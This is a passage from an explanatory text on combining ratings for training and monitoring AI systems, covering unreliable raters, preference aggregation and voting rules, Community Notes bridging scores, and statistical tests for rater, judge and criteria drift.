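The proof relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing about which items are best, so that they form a large group with similar rankings. If 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. Dishonest raters can form the other four and make them look just as consistent by copying the honest pattern of ratings and shuffling which items it applies to. The ratings alone can't distinguish these groups, so the evaluator's own labels are necessary when fewer than half the raters are reliable. But the evaluator only has to choose between a few groups, which takes far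 fewer labels than checking every rater.

The algorithm has to find these groups even though two raters will rarely have scored the same items:

1. It fills in a list of top items for every rater. The lists must fit the ratings that the raters gave, and a constraint limits how many different patterns they can follow. Each list can contain only a share β of the items. Otherwise a spammer who gave top marks to half of everything would have more influence than an honest rater who praised one item in ten.
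2. The evaluator rates a small random sample of items. This happens after the raters have finished, so dishonest raters can't adapt to it.
3. The algorithm scores each rater's list against the evaluator's ratings, averages the best-scoring share α of the lists and selects items from that average.

The theorem assumes nothing about the dishonest raters, but it assumes that the reliable ones make independent errors and tend to rank items as the evaluator would, though some can be harsher than others. A misunderstanding shared by honest raters could therefore still make the method fail. If items are simply good or bad and reliable raters are right only 60% of the time, the guarantee weakens to a loss of 6ε.

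Each rater must rate far more items than the evaluator. Suppose 40% of raters are reliable and the evaluator wants the best half of the items with a tolerance of 0.2. If both constants were 1, the evaluator would rate about 160 items and each rater about 20,000. If only 20% of raters were reliable, each would have to rate eight times as many. Steinhardt and colleagues think the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary, while the evaluator's is close to the minimum. Our developer has only 1,000 answers, so the theorem is unlikely to guarantee anything useful.

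The developer can still use the principle. In the copying example, the good rater and the two copiers disagree on 42% of comparisons, and the good rater is right in six out of seven of these disagreements. If the developer carefully judged 20 of the disagreements, the good rater would be right on about 17 and the copiers on about three, which is enough to reverse the formula's estimate of who is more reliable.

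## Disagreement that is not error

Dawid-Skene and similar methods give low reliability scores both to careless raters and to raters who want something different from the others. A developer who wants to treat these two groups differently may need evidence beyond ordinary labels.

### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose our developer collects labels on 1,000 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair are correct, but one is blunt and the other is hedged. Two raters judge each pair, and nobody judges more than one pair. The raters choose the hedged answer 70% of the time. One possible explanation is that everyone prefers the hedged answer but, in their hurry, clicks the wrong button 30% of the time. Another is that 70% of raters always prefer hedged answers and 30% always prefer blunt ones. In both cases, two raters who judge the same pair will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²),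 so no statistical method can separate the explanations using these labels.

Repeated labels can distinguish hurried raters from raters with settled tastes. If the developer shows raters the same pair a month later with the answers' positions swapped, hurried raters will repeat their choice 58% of the time, and raters with settled tastes will always repeat it. The developer can also tell them apart by having each rater judge many pairs. Two raters with settled tastes will agree on every pair or on none, while any two hurried raters will agree on about 58%.

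But a consistent rater may still be mistaken. Someone who dislikes blunt answers but thinks the task is to mark the worse one will also choose the blunt answer every time. Asking for reasons can reveal this, though people sometimes invent reasons after the fact. It also helps to know who the dissenters are. If most of them are nurses, they may know something about how patients read caveats, or their training may have given them all the same misconception. The pattern doesn't show which is true, but it helps the developer decide whom to ask.

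### What pooled comparisons add up to

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what a reward model learns when it pools labels from people who want different things. They use "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. Their argument has four premises:

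1. How good an output is depends on the hidden context. Output a has a utility u(a, z) in context z.
2. In each context, the rater picks the output with the higher utility. The label shows which output is better, but not by how much.
3. The reward model never sees z. Even with unlimited labels, all it can learn about two outputs is the share of contexts in which each one wins.
4. Standard training fits one Bradley-Terry score per output to these shares.

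They prove that the resulting scores rank outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule. Here, an output's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other outputs, assuming raters compare all pairs equally often. Ignoring any penalty on large scores, the best fit makes each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by actual wins.

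Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A, with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B. The other 40% strongly prefer B, with a utility of 10 for B and 0 for A. A wins 60% of comparisons, so it scores log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 above B, and training steers the model towards A. But the average utility is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B.

If the 40% had valued B at 1 instead of 10, B's average would be 0.4 and A would be the better choice, but every label would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

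Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

Pooling does less harm when the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every output, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings can differ when context matters much more for some outputs than for others, as it does for information about grants.

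The second premise is the most open to question. If each rater instead followed the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, the 60% would choose A only 73% of the time, while the 40% would almost always choose B. B would then win 56% of the comparisons, because the majority's weak preference would make their choices less consistent. But a developer can't rely on this, because people can be perfectly consistent about things that hardly matter to them, such as British spelling.

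### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each output a range of possible scores. In one version, it predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for each output:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A large σ suggests that an output's value depends heavily on information the reward model isn't given. A second, "categorical" version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

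They tested both versions on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The reward model was not given the question each rater had answered, so the question was hidden context. To detect it, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores the outputs explained. For the mean-and-deviation version, the outputs explained 89% of the variation with the helpfulness labels alone, 77% with the harmlessness labels alone and 53% with both.

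They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts on which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. In the "cautious" rows, the reward model ranks each answer by the 1st percentile of its range of scores instead of the middle.

| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
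|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a range did worse than the standard model until the researchers added the cautious ranking. The test measured only which answers the reward models scored higher, not how a chatbot trained with those models would behave. The cautious ranking makes sense when one serious objection should outweigh several mild approvals, as with harmful answers. On a divisive political question, it would probably favour bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

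The method can't recover average utility either. In the example with A and B, a 60% win rate determines only the ratio of the gap in mean utility to the combined spread. Making both the gap and the spread ten times as large would leave the win rate unchanged.

### Comparing one person's preferences with another's

The claim that B is better on average depends on comparing one person's 10 with another person's 1. Economists have objected to such comparisons since at least the 1930s. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten changes none of their choices, so their choices can't determine the unit. They can't determine the zero point either, because pairwise labels identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. On this view, saying that the minority cares ten times as much has no clear meaning.

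However, pooling labels involves the same comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda count is also the average of its percentile in each person's ranking. Standard training therefore puts everyone on a common scale too, by treating a move from the bottom of a person's ranking to the top as worth the same to everyone. This is hard to believe in the Pell Grant example, where one student may lose the chance to go to college while another has to skip a paragraph.

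The objection does show that developers can't tell from clicks how strong a preference is, but they can use other evidence, such as how much money is at stake or what people would give up to get their way. That evidence supports rough comparisons, but not a ratio of exactly 10 to 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

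### Choosing whom the rule protects

Developers can choose among several aggregation rules, which give different results in the example:

| Rule | Result | What it protects | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | A | The more numerous side, however mild its preference | Only the labels |
| Highest average utility | B | Total benefit, including a minority's strong interests | Comparable strengths of preference |
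| Best result for the worst-off group | A ten times in eleven | The group that the model serves worst | Known groups and comparable scores |
| Pareto optimality | A, B or any mixture | Every group, against changes that hurt it and help nobody | Known or inferred groups |
| Personalisation | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | Each group separately | A way to tell users apart |

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward can't represent diverse groups and proposes maximising the reward of the worst-off group. Its experiments used GPT-2, with sentiment and conciseness as competing aims, and the larger Tulu2-7B. In the example, the 40% get nothing if the model always gives A, and the 60% get nothing if it always gives B. If the model gives A ten times in eleven, both groups get an average utility of 0.91, so the average across all users is also 0.91, compared with 4 for always giving B. The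 group with the milder preference gets its preferred output far more often because it gains less each time.

This rule depends on comparisons between people as much as averaging does. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores doesn't change any labels, but it can change which group counts as worst off. Raters may also gain by making their group look worse off than it is.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for models that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. This avoids comparing how strongly each group holds its preferences, but it often leaves the hard choice unresolved, as with A and B.

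*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging serves subgroups poorly, and adapts the reward to the individual user. Giving each group its preferred answer raises average utility to 4.6, more than any shared answer could. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) recommends comparing three answers at a time to learn about unrecorded differences between raters, because a three-way comparison shows which preferences occur together in the same person. But personalisation can't settle what everyone should see in a public fact-check, or which dangerous requests a model should refuse.

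### Three voting rules, three winners

When everyone has to share one answer, developers can also draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the outcome depends on the rule for combining rankings. In its example, 23 people rank three options: four choose ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

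| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second gives A 20, B 24 and C 25 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
| Ranked pairs | A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the rule ignores the narrowest, A's win over B | B |

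In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all four of these conditions: it always produces a consistent ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, it decides between A and B using only how people rank those two, and it never lets one person's preferences determine the result whatever everyone else wants. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that such rules should give up the third condition and let other options affect the choice between A and B.

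Conitzer and colleagues note that the Borda count handles near-copies of an option badly, and the answers compared for a language model may include near-copies. In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer A to B. If we add B2, a reworded B that everyone finds slightly worse, A beats each of the other two 60% of the time, averaging 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and B2 every time, averaging 70%. B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Under instant runoff or ranked pairs, A would still win. With a standard reward model, the preferred answer can therefore depend on how many variants of each answer the developer included.

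One proposal is to have a small jury rank the same answers, combine the rankings with a voting rule the developer has chosen openly, and train the reward model on the result. With a jury of five, the same budget would cover a fifth as many prompts as it would with one rater per prompt.

### Prompts with several acceptable answers

A forced choice always produces a winner, even when raters would have been happy with either answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens. Twenty Malaysians judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not and gave a reason. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted more than one answer. The paper illustrates the idea with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became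 independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-accepted answer. The 79% figure therefore can't show whether participants recognised several valid points of view or simply accepted answers readily.

The written reasons are more informative. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted another that balanced moral principle with career obligations and offered realistic options. Such reasons suggest that the second answer had its own merits, but Chua and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such reasoning was.

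The study also found a tie for first place on 44 of the prompts, where choosing a single winner would be arbitrary. Our developer could detect such cases by asking whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which is better.

### Bridging and the Community Notes formula

Bridging scores an item by the support it gets from raters who usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate them. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful". Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the core formula:

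predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall mean.
- i_u is the rater's intercept, which is higher for raters who tend to find notes helpful.
- i_n is the note's intercept, which measures support that the other terms can't explain.
- f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's factors, which represent their viewpoints. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash.

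The algorithm fits all these numbers to the ratings by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on large values. It has no data on which side each rater is on, but Li and Bakker (2026) say in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the rater factor closely tracks political ideology, negative on the left and positive on the right. X shows a note to everyone if its intercept is above a threshold, typically 0.40, subject to further checks against abuse.

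To see how this works, ignore the penalty and suppose that μ is 0.2, all rater intercepts are zero, and 90 raters have a factor of +1 and 10 have −1. All 90 rate the first note helpful, and all 10 rate it not helpful. Its average rating is 0.9, but the formula gives

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

so f_n is 0.5 and i_n is only 0.3. X wouldn't show this note. A second note averages 0.8 in both groups. Its factor is zero and its intercept is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so X would show it despite its lower average.

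In this example, a note's intercept is the midpoint of the two groups' averages, minus 0.2, so group size doesn't matter. To pass, a note needs a midpoint above 0.6. If all 90 raters in one group find it helpful, only three of the ten in the other group have to agree. Bridging therefore gives the smaller group a lot of influence but not a veto.

The penalty pulls intercepts towards zero, which mostly affects notes with few ratings. Suppose equal numbers from each side rate the second note, and the penalty counts as much as six ratings. The note's intercept would be 0.3 after six ratings and 0.55 after 60. This pull towards zero leaves most notes undecided. In the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues analysed, 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had "helpful" status, 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% needed more ratings.

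### AI-written notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes alongside people, with only people rating them. X admitted its first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that its main AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. The bridging formula is therefore now combining human ratings of AI output on a large scale.

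Their ratings also help train the AI writer. Miller and colleagues used Community Notes data to train one model to write notes and another to reject drafts that raters probably wouldn't find helpful. A third model deletes published notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, and the AI writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings. But it also means a high display rate partly measures how well the system predicts raters' reactions.

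Li and Bakker ran a separate AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. Yet X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones.

The AI writer's late start probably explains much of this gap. It could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes often arrived after the human ones and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The penalty therefore lowered the AI notes' scores more. Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, though the difference in how many would qualify for display was not statistically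 significant.

### Agreement is not truth

Suppose the 90 raters all rate an accurate note not helpful because it contradicts something they believe, and the other 10 rate it helpful. Its intercept is 0.3, the same as that of the first note, which only the 90 liked. The intercept therefore doesn't separate an accurate note that one side rejects from a misleading note that one side likes. The formula can also approve a note that repeats a mistake both sides share. Ratings can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy, too. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and lost its "helpful" status after a Telegram channel urged followers to rate it down.

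Miller and colleagues defend the system by citing a study which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Raters on both sides may well reward good sources, at least where they exist. But the study covered only one subject, and its accuracy figure doesn't measure how many accurate notes never got enough support to appear.

Our developer could reasonably use bridging to choose how a model should phrase an answer on a divisive subject, where part of the goal is for both sides to accept the answer. The developer would still need raters who check the answer against evidence to find out whether it is true.

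## Raters and criteria that change over time

The methods so far ignore when people gave their labels. But a rater may become less careful over several months, and the developer may change their mind about what a good answer looks like. A reliability estimate that averages over such a change can be wrong for both periods. If a rater is right 95% of the time in the first half of a job and 65% in the second, the estimate is 80%, which gives the early labels too little weight and the late ones too much.

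### Five changes that can look alike

| Change | What it is | What a second rating of old outputs shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | A rater labels the same output differently on different occasions, with no overall direction | Labels change both ways about equally often |
| Rater drift | A rater's way of labelling the same kind of item shifts systematically | That rater's labels shift, but the evaluator's own labels don't |
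| Criteria drift | The standard itself shifts as the evaluator or the raters see more outputs | The evaluator's own labels shift |
| Change in the judge model | The provider updates the model, or somebody edits its prompt | The judge's scores shift, usually from one date onwards |
| Change in the outputs | The system gets better or worse, or users ask it different things | Labels on old outputs stay the same, and only new outputs score differently |

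Suppose a rater approves 80% of our developer's answers in January, and the figure falls steadily to 70% by June. The same decline could occur because the model got worse, or because the model stayed the same and the rater became stricter, so that by June she rejects one in eight of the answers she would have approved in January.

The developer can check whether the model got worse or the rater became stricter by slipping 200 of the January answers into the June queue. The rater will approve about 160 of them again if only the model got worse, and about 140 if only she became stricter. If she approves 150, each explanation accounts for about half the fall.

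### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Raters sometimes give very different scores to the same content. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in PRISM who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard chatbot greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, they found a rater who gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, though 71% were within 15 points of each other.

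According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified these raters as follows:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. The researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three models agreed.
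2. For each rater, they calculated the variance of the ratings within each theme, provided the rater had judged at least five of its prompts.
3. They divided this by the variance of random groups of the same size, drawn from all of that person's ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across random prompts, and a lower ratio means that they vary less.
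4. They split the raters at the median ratio.

The paper's details support smaller effects than its abstract claims. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher, on average, than those of the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure also seems to combine two results. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority label. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the label changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. If the dataset has 150 prompts, the total of 28 is close to 18.6% of them, but filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only 17, or about 11%. Some of those 17 were probably close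 calls that a different random panel could also have reversed.

The inconsistency measure has a more basic problem, because it compares ratings of different prompts. A rater who gives a harm rating of 90 to a request for a stranger's home address and 10 to a question about protecting one's own data will seem inconsistent about privacy, while a rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions personal data will seem consistent. This could help explain why raters with higher inconsistency ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (r = −0.65). Raters who judge by topic may be both more consistent and stricter, in which case the filter favors strict raters.

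Whether filtering restores the evaluator's intent therefore depends on why people's ratings vary. A developer who wants raters to apply the developer's own standard can check whether filtering helps by carefully judging the prompts whose majority label changed and seeing whether the original or the filtered majority was right more often. Ghafouri and colleagues did not make this comparison and leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

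Filtering is harder to defend if the aim is to learn what the public thinks, because many people have unsettled views. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no opinion from people who form one on the spot, depending on which aspect of the question they notice. Opinions formed on the spot still contain some information. Removing everyone whose ratings vary would make the public look more certain than it is and, in this dataset, stricter. Age, education, politics and other traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude a recognisable demographic group, but it would disproportionately remove more lenient raters. A better first step is to add an "unsure" button, which Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend, and report how often people use it.

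### Hidden repeats

An evaluator can measure inconsistency directly by showing raters some items twice without telling them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session, so that raters don't just remember their first answer. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

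That gives each rater 100 repeats. Suppose one rater changes 20 of her labels, 16 from "approve" to "reject" and 4 the other way. If her habits haven't changed, both directions are equally likely, even if she approves 90% of everything, because "approve, then reject" and "reject, then approve" are the same two events in a different order. The sign test gives the probability that 20 coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 16–4 in either direction. That probability is about 1.2%, so drift is the more likely explanation. A 10–10 split would suggest random inconsistency.

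The developer must choose the repeats without regard to the first labels. If the developer repeated only rejected answers, every change would be from "reject" to "approve", whether or not the rater had drifted.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) studies the overused phrase "rather than". Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences containing it, mostly from recent papers on language technology, and marked whether each use annoyed them. Each also relabelled 80 hidden repeats, and the first annotator gave the same label to 61 and the second to 67. The first switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, while the second switched to it twice and never away. Neither imbalance is statistically significant (p = 1 and p = 0.5).

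These results show a fair amount of inconsistency, but they can't rule out drift. A sign test needs at least six changes to reach significance at the usual 5% level, so two changes could not have shown drift, and seven could have done so only if all went in the same direction. If a rater changes one label in five, the minimum of 15–20 repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest will usually produce only three or four changes. That is enough repeats to spot someone answering at random, but not to detect drift.

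The timing of repeats also matters, because repeats within one session can't reveal drift between sessions. Zamaraeva and colleagues labelled their sentences in two batches on different days, and each repeat came from the same batch as its original. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, while the rate stayed flat within each batch. The rise could be chance (p = 0.07 across the whole labelling order), but if it was drift between the two days, the repeats could not have detected it. The first annotator felt increasingly annoyed by the phrase, yet that person's rate for 2026 papers hardly moved, from 11.5% to 11.6%, which suggests that raters' impressions of their own drift are weak evidence.

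Over longer periods, changes can have a pattern that a sign test misses. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven plot functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between attempts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had designed the labelling scheme. In two of the myths, the expert started the same function one step earlier or later about twice as often as expected by chance. This is only one person, but it suggests checking which labels replace which, as well as counting changes.

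### Accuracy within a single session

If the right answers are known, the evaluator can track a rater's accuracy from item to item. In the public dataset CIFAR-10H, 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as "cat" and "truck", with an average accuracy of 94.9%. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, compared the first and second halves of each worker's session and found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Other workers remained accurate on the same photographs, so harder images did not cause the drop.

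If everyone were right 94.9% of the time throughout, chance would produce only one or two drops this large. Chance would produce more among less accurate workers, so some of the 18 may not have drifted. But some workers clearly lapsed. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch in the middle and then recovered.

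Eighteen people are only 0.7% of the workers, and they do little harm in CIFAR-10H because each image has about 51 labels. They would do more harm if a developer collected only one label per answer. Drift can also be much more common in tiring work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

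Nine of the 18 workers, including the one who lapsed and recovered, passed the dataset's attention checks. Each session had only ten checks, so a short lapse could easily fall between them. Easy checks catch people who have stopped looking, but they may also miss those who are just less careful.

### Watching anchor items with a betting test

Anchor items, which have trusted labels, can provide a similar record when most right answers are unknown. The developer mixes them into the ordinary queue and tracks how often each rater agrees with their labels. Unlike hidden repeats, which compare a rater with her earlier self, anchors compare her with the evaluator. The set of anchors should include some difficult cases and be large enough that raters don't learn to recognise them.

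The developer will want to check the results continuously, but this makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the developer runs it once, but running it again after every new item adds more chances for a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tried a test of this kind on data streams in which nothing had changed, and the test raised an alarm in 75% of them.

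A betting test avoids this problem. Suppose a rater normally agrees with the anchors 90% of the time, and the developer wants to know if this falls to 75%. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each anchor, they multiply it by the probability of the result at 75% agreement divided by its probability at 90%:

after a disagreement: 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5

after an agreement: 0.75 / 0.90 ≈ 0.833

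The developer raises the alarm as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the rater disagrees with seven of the first 20 anchors, the stake ends at about 57. With six disagreements, it ends at 2.5⁶ × 0.833¹⁴ ≈ 19. But the developer checks after every anchor, so six disagreements also trigger the alarm if the sixth comes on the 19th anchor or earlier, because the stake has then passed 20.

The developer may look after every item because the bets are fair if nothing has changed. On average, each anchor then multiplies the stake by

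0.9 × 0.833 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1

No rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable. If the stake had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler could profit on average by stopping there, since 5% of 20 is already the original stake of 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the developer watches. This is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. This kind of monitoring is somewhat less sensitive than a single test planned for exactly 20 anchors, which would already flag five disagreements.

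This example is simplified to assume that the developer knows the 90% baseline exactly and that one result doesn't affect the next. If the true baseline were 88%, the stake would grow by about 3% per anchor on average, and the 5% guarantee would fail. A drop to 85% would usually go undetected, because the stake still tends to shrink at that level. A long period of high agreement also delays detection. After 100 anchors with 90% agreement, the stake is about 0.0007, and it would typically need about 110 anchors at 75% agreement to reach 20, compared with about 30 from a fresh start. The developer can restart the test at intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

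### Has the system changed, or the judge?

Li uses betting tests to monitor products that a judge model scores continuously. A provider can update the judge without notice, so a falling score might mean that the product has gotten worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li's method runs two tests side by side.

The main test checks for a fall in the product's quality. A cheap judge model scores every output, and an expensive one scores a sample, whose scores correct the cheap judge's errors much as in prediction-powered inference. The anchor test checks for a change in the expensive judge. At regular intervals, that judge scores a randomly chosen anchor, an old output with a fixed human score. The test tracks whether the gap between the two scores has shifted in either direction since the start. The size of each bet depends on earlier anchors and stays at or near zero while they show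 no shift, which avoids most of the delay in the simple example.

The anchors' text never changes, so a change in the product can't affect them. If the gap moves, the judge must have changed. But a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs and can set off the main test first. Li therefore blames the judge if the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test does, or within a set number of outputs afterward (the guard window). If only the main test has raised an alarm when the window closes, Li blames the system.

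Li tried this on two real changes to a judge. In the first, a newer version of Google's Gemini replaced an older one and scored slightly more leniently. The method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. In the second, a stricter scoring prompt also distorted the main test, and the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300. When Li repeated the experiment on summaries, the stricter prompt shifted the scores more, and the method was correct in all 240 runs. The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every output.

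These results are good, but Li tested only two changes, which is a small sample. The anchors can only reveal changes that affect the kinds of output they contain. If the new judge is harsher only on computer code and no anchor contains code, the method will wrongly identify the product as the cause. A longer guard window gives the anchors more time to expose a changed judge, but it delays the response when the product really has got worse. If the judge and the product change at about the same time, the method identifies only the judge as the cause, so the developer should check the product again once the judge is fixed.

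### When the standard itself moves

All these tests assume that the anchor labels are still right. Shreya Shankar and colleagues gave a reason to doubt this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which introduced the term "criteria drift". They built a tool that helps people write automatic checks for language-model outputs and watched nine practitioners use it. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also led them to change those criteria. If this is typical, evaluators can't fully write down their criteria before seeing what the model produces.

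For example, our developer might begin by rewarding any answer that includes a caveat about uncertainty. After reading a few hundred answers, they notice that nearly all of them end with "I may be wrong", and decide that a caveat counts only if it names the doubtful point. Some anchors they labelled "good" in January would be "bad" under the new rule. A rater who follows that rule will disagree with the old labels and seem to be drifting, while one who ignored the update will look reliable.

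The standard can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Zamaraeva and colleagues discuss several ways labelling itself might change a reader. Repetition can make a phrase more irritating, and practice teaches people to notice patterns they had missed. They also cite 2018 experiments by David Levari and colleagues, in which people widened a category as examples of it became rarer, even when the researchers warned them or paid them not to. If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, they may mark milder flaws as serious as a model improves. The measured failure rate could then stay flat even though the model is making fewer serious mistakes.

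Some shifts of this kind don't need correcting. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that people who read many recent papers also see "rather than" constantly, so an annotator who is tired of it resembles a real reader. Similarly, a rater who has seen a chatbot's stock phrase 500 times may be a good guide to how daily users will react to it, though that rater is a poor guide to how new users will.

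To separate criteria drift from rater drift, the evaluator can relabel the anchors without looking at the old labels or the raters' recent ones. Suppose a rater used to agree with 90 of 100 anchors and now agrees with 75. The evaluator relabels all 100:

- If the evaluator's labels stay almost the same, the standard hasn't moved and the rater has.
- If the evaluator changes 18 labels, all of them among the 25 on which the rater disagreed, the rater now matches 93 of the new labels. The standard has moved, and she has moved with it.
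- If the evaluator changes labels on which the rater still agrees with the old version, she is applying an outdated standard and needs the new guidelines.

The same comparison works for a judge model. If the developer has tightened the judge's prompt to match a new standard, Li's anchor test should correctly detect that the judge has changed, but the anchors' human scores are outdated, not the judge.

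Evaluators are also inconsistent, so a few changed labels don't prove that the standard has moved. The sign test can help here too, and so can asking the evaluator to state a rule that explains the changes. A rule such as "Caveats must name the doubtful point" is a new criterion that the developer can add to the guidelines. If the evaluator can't state a rule, a second person should relabel the same anchors, ideally someone whose judgment hasn't been influenced by weeks of reading the model's answers.

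Once the evaluator accepts a new standard, the developer should keep the old labels with their dates, calculate a new baseline and restart the betting test. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable. To find out whether the model has improved since January, the developer has to relabel a sample of the January answers under the June standard.

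## Rewarding honest labels when nobody knows the right answer

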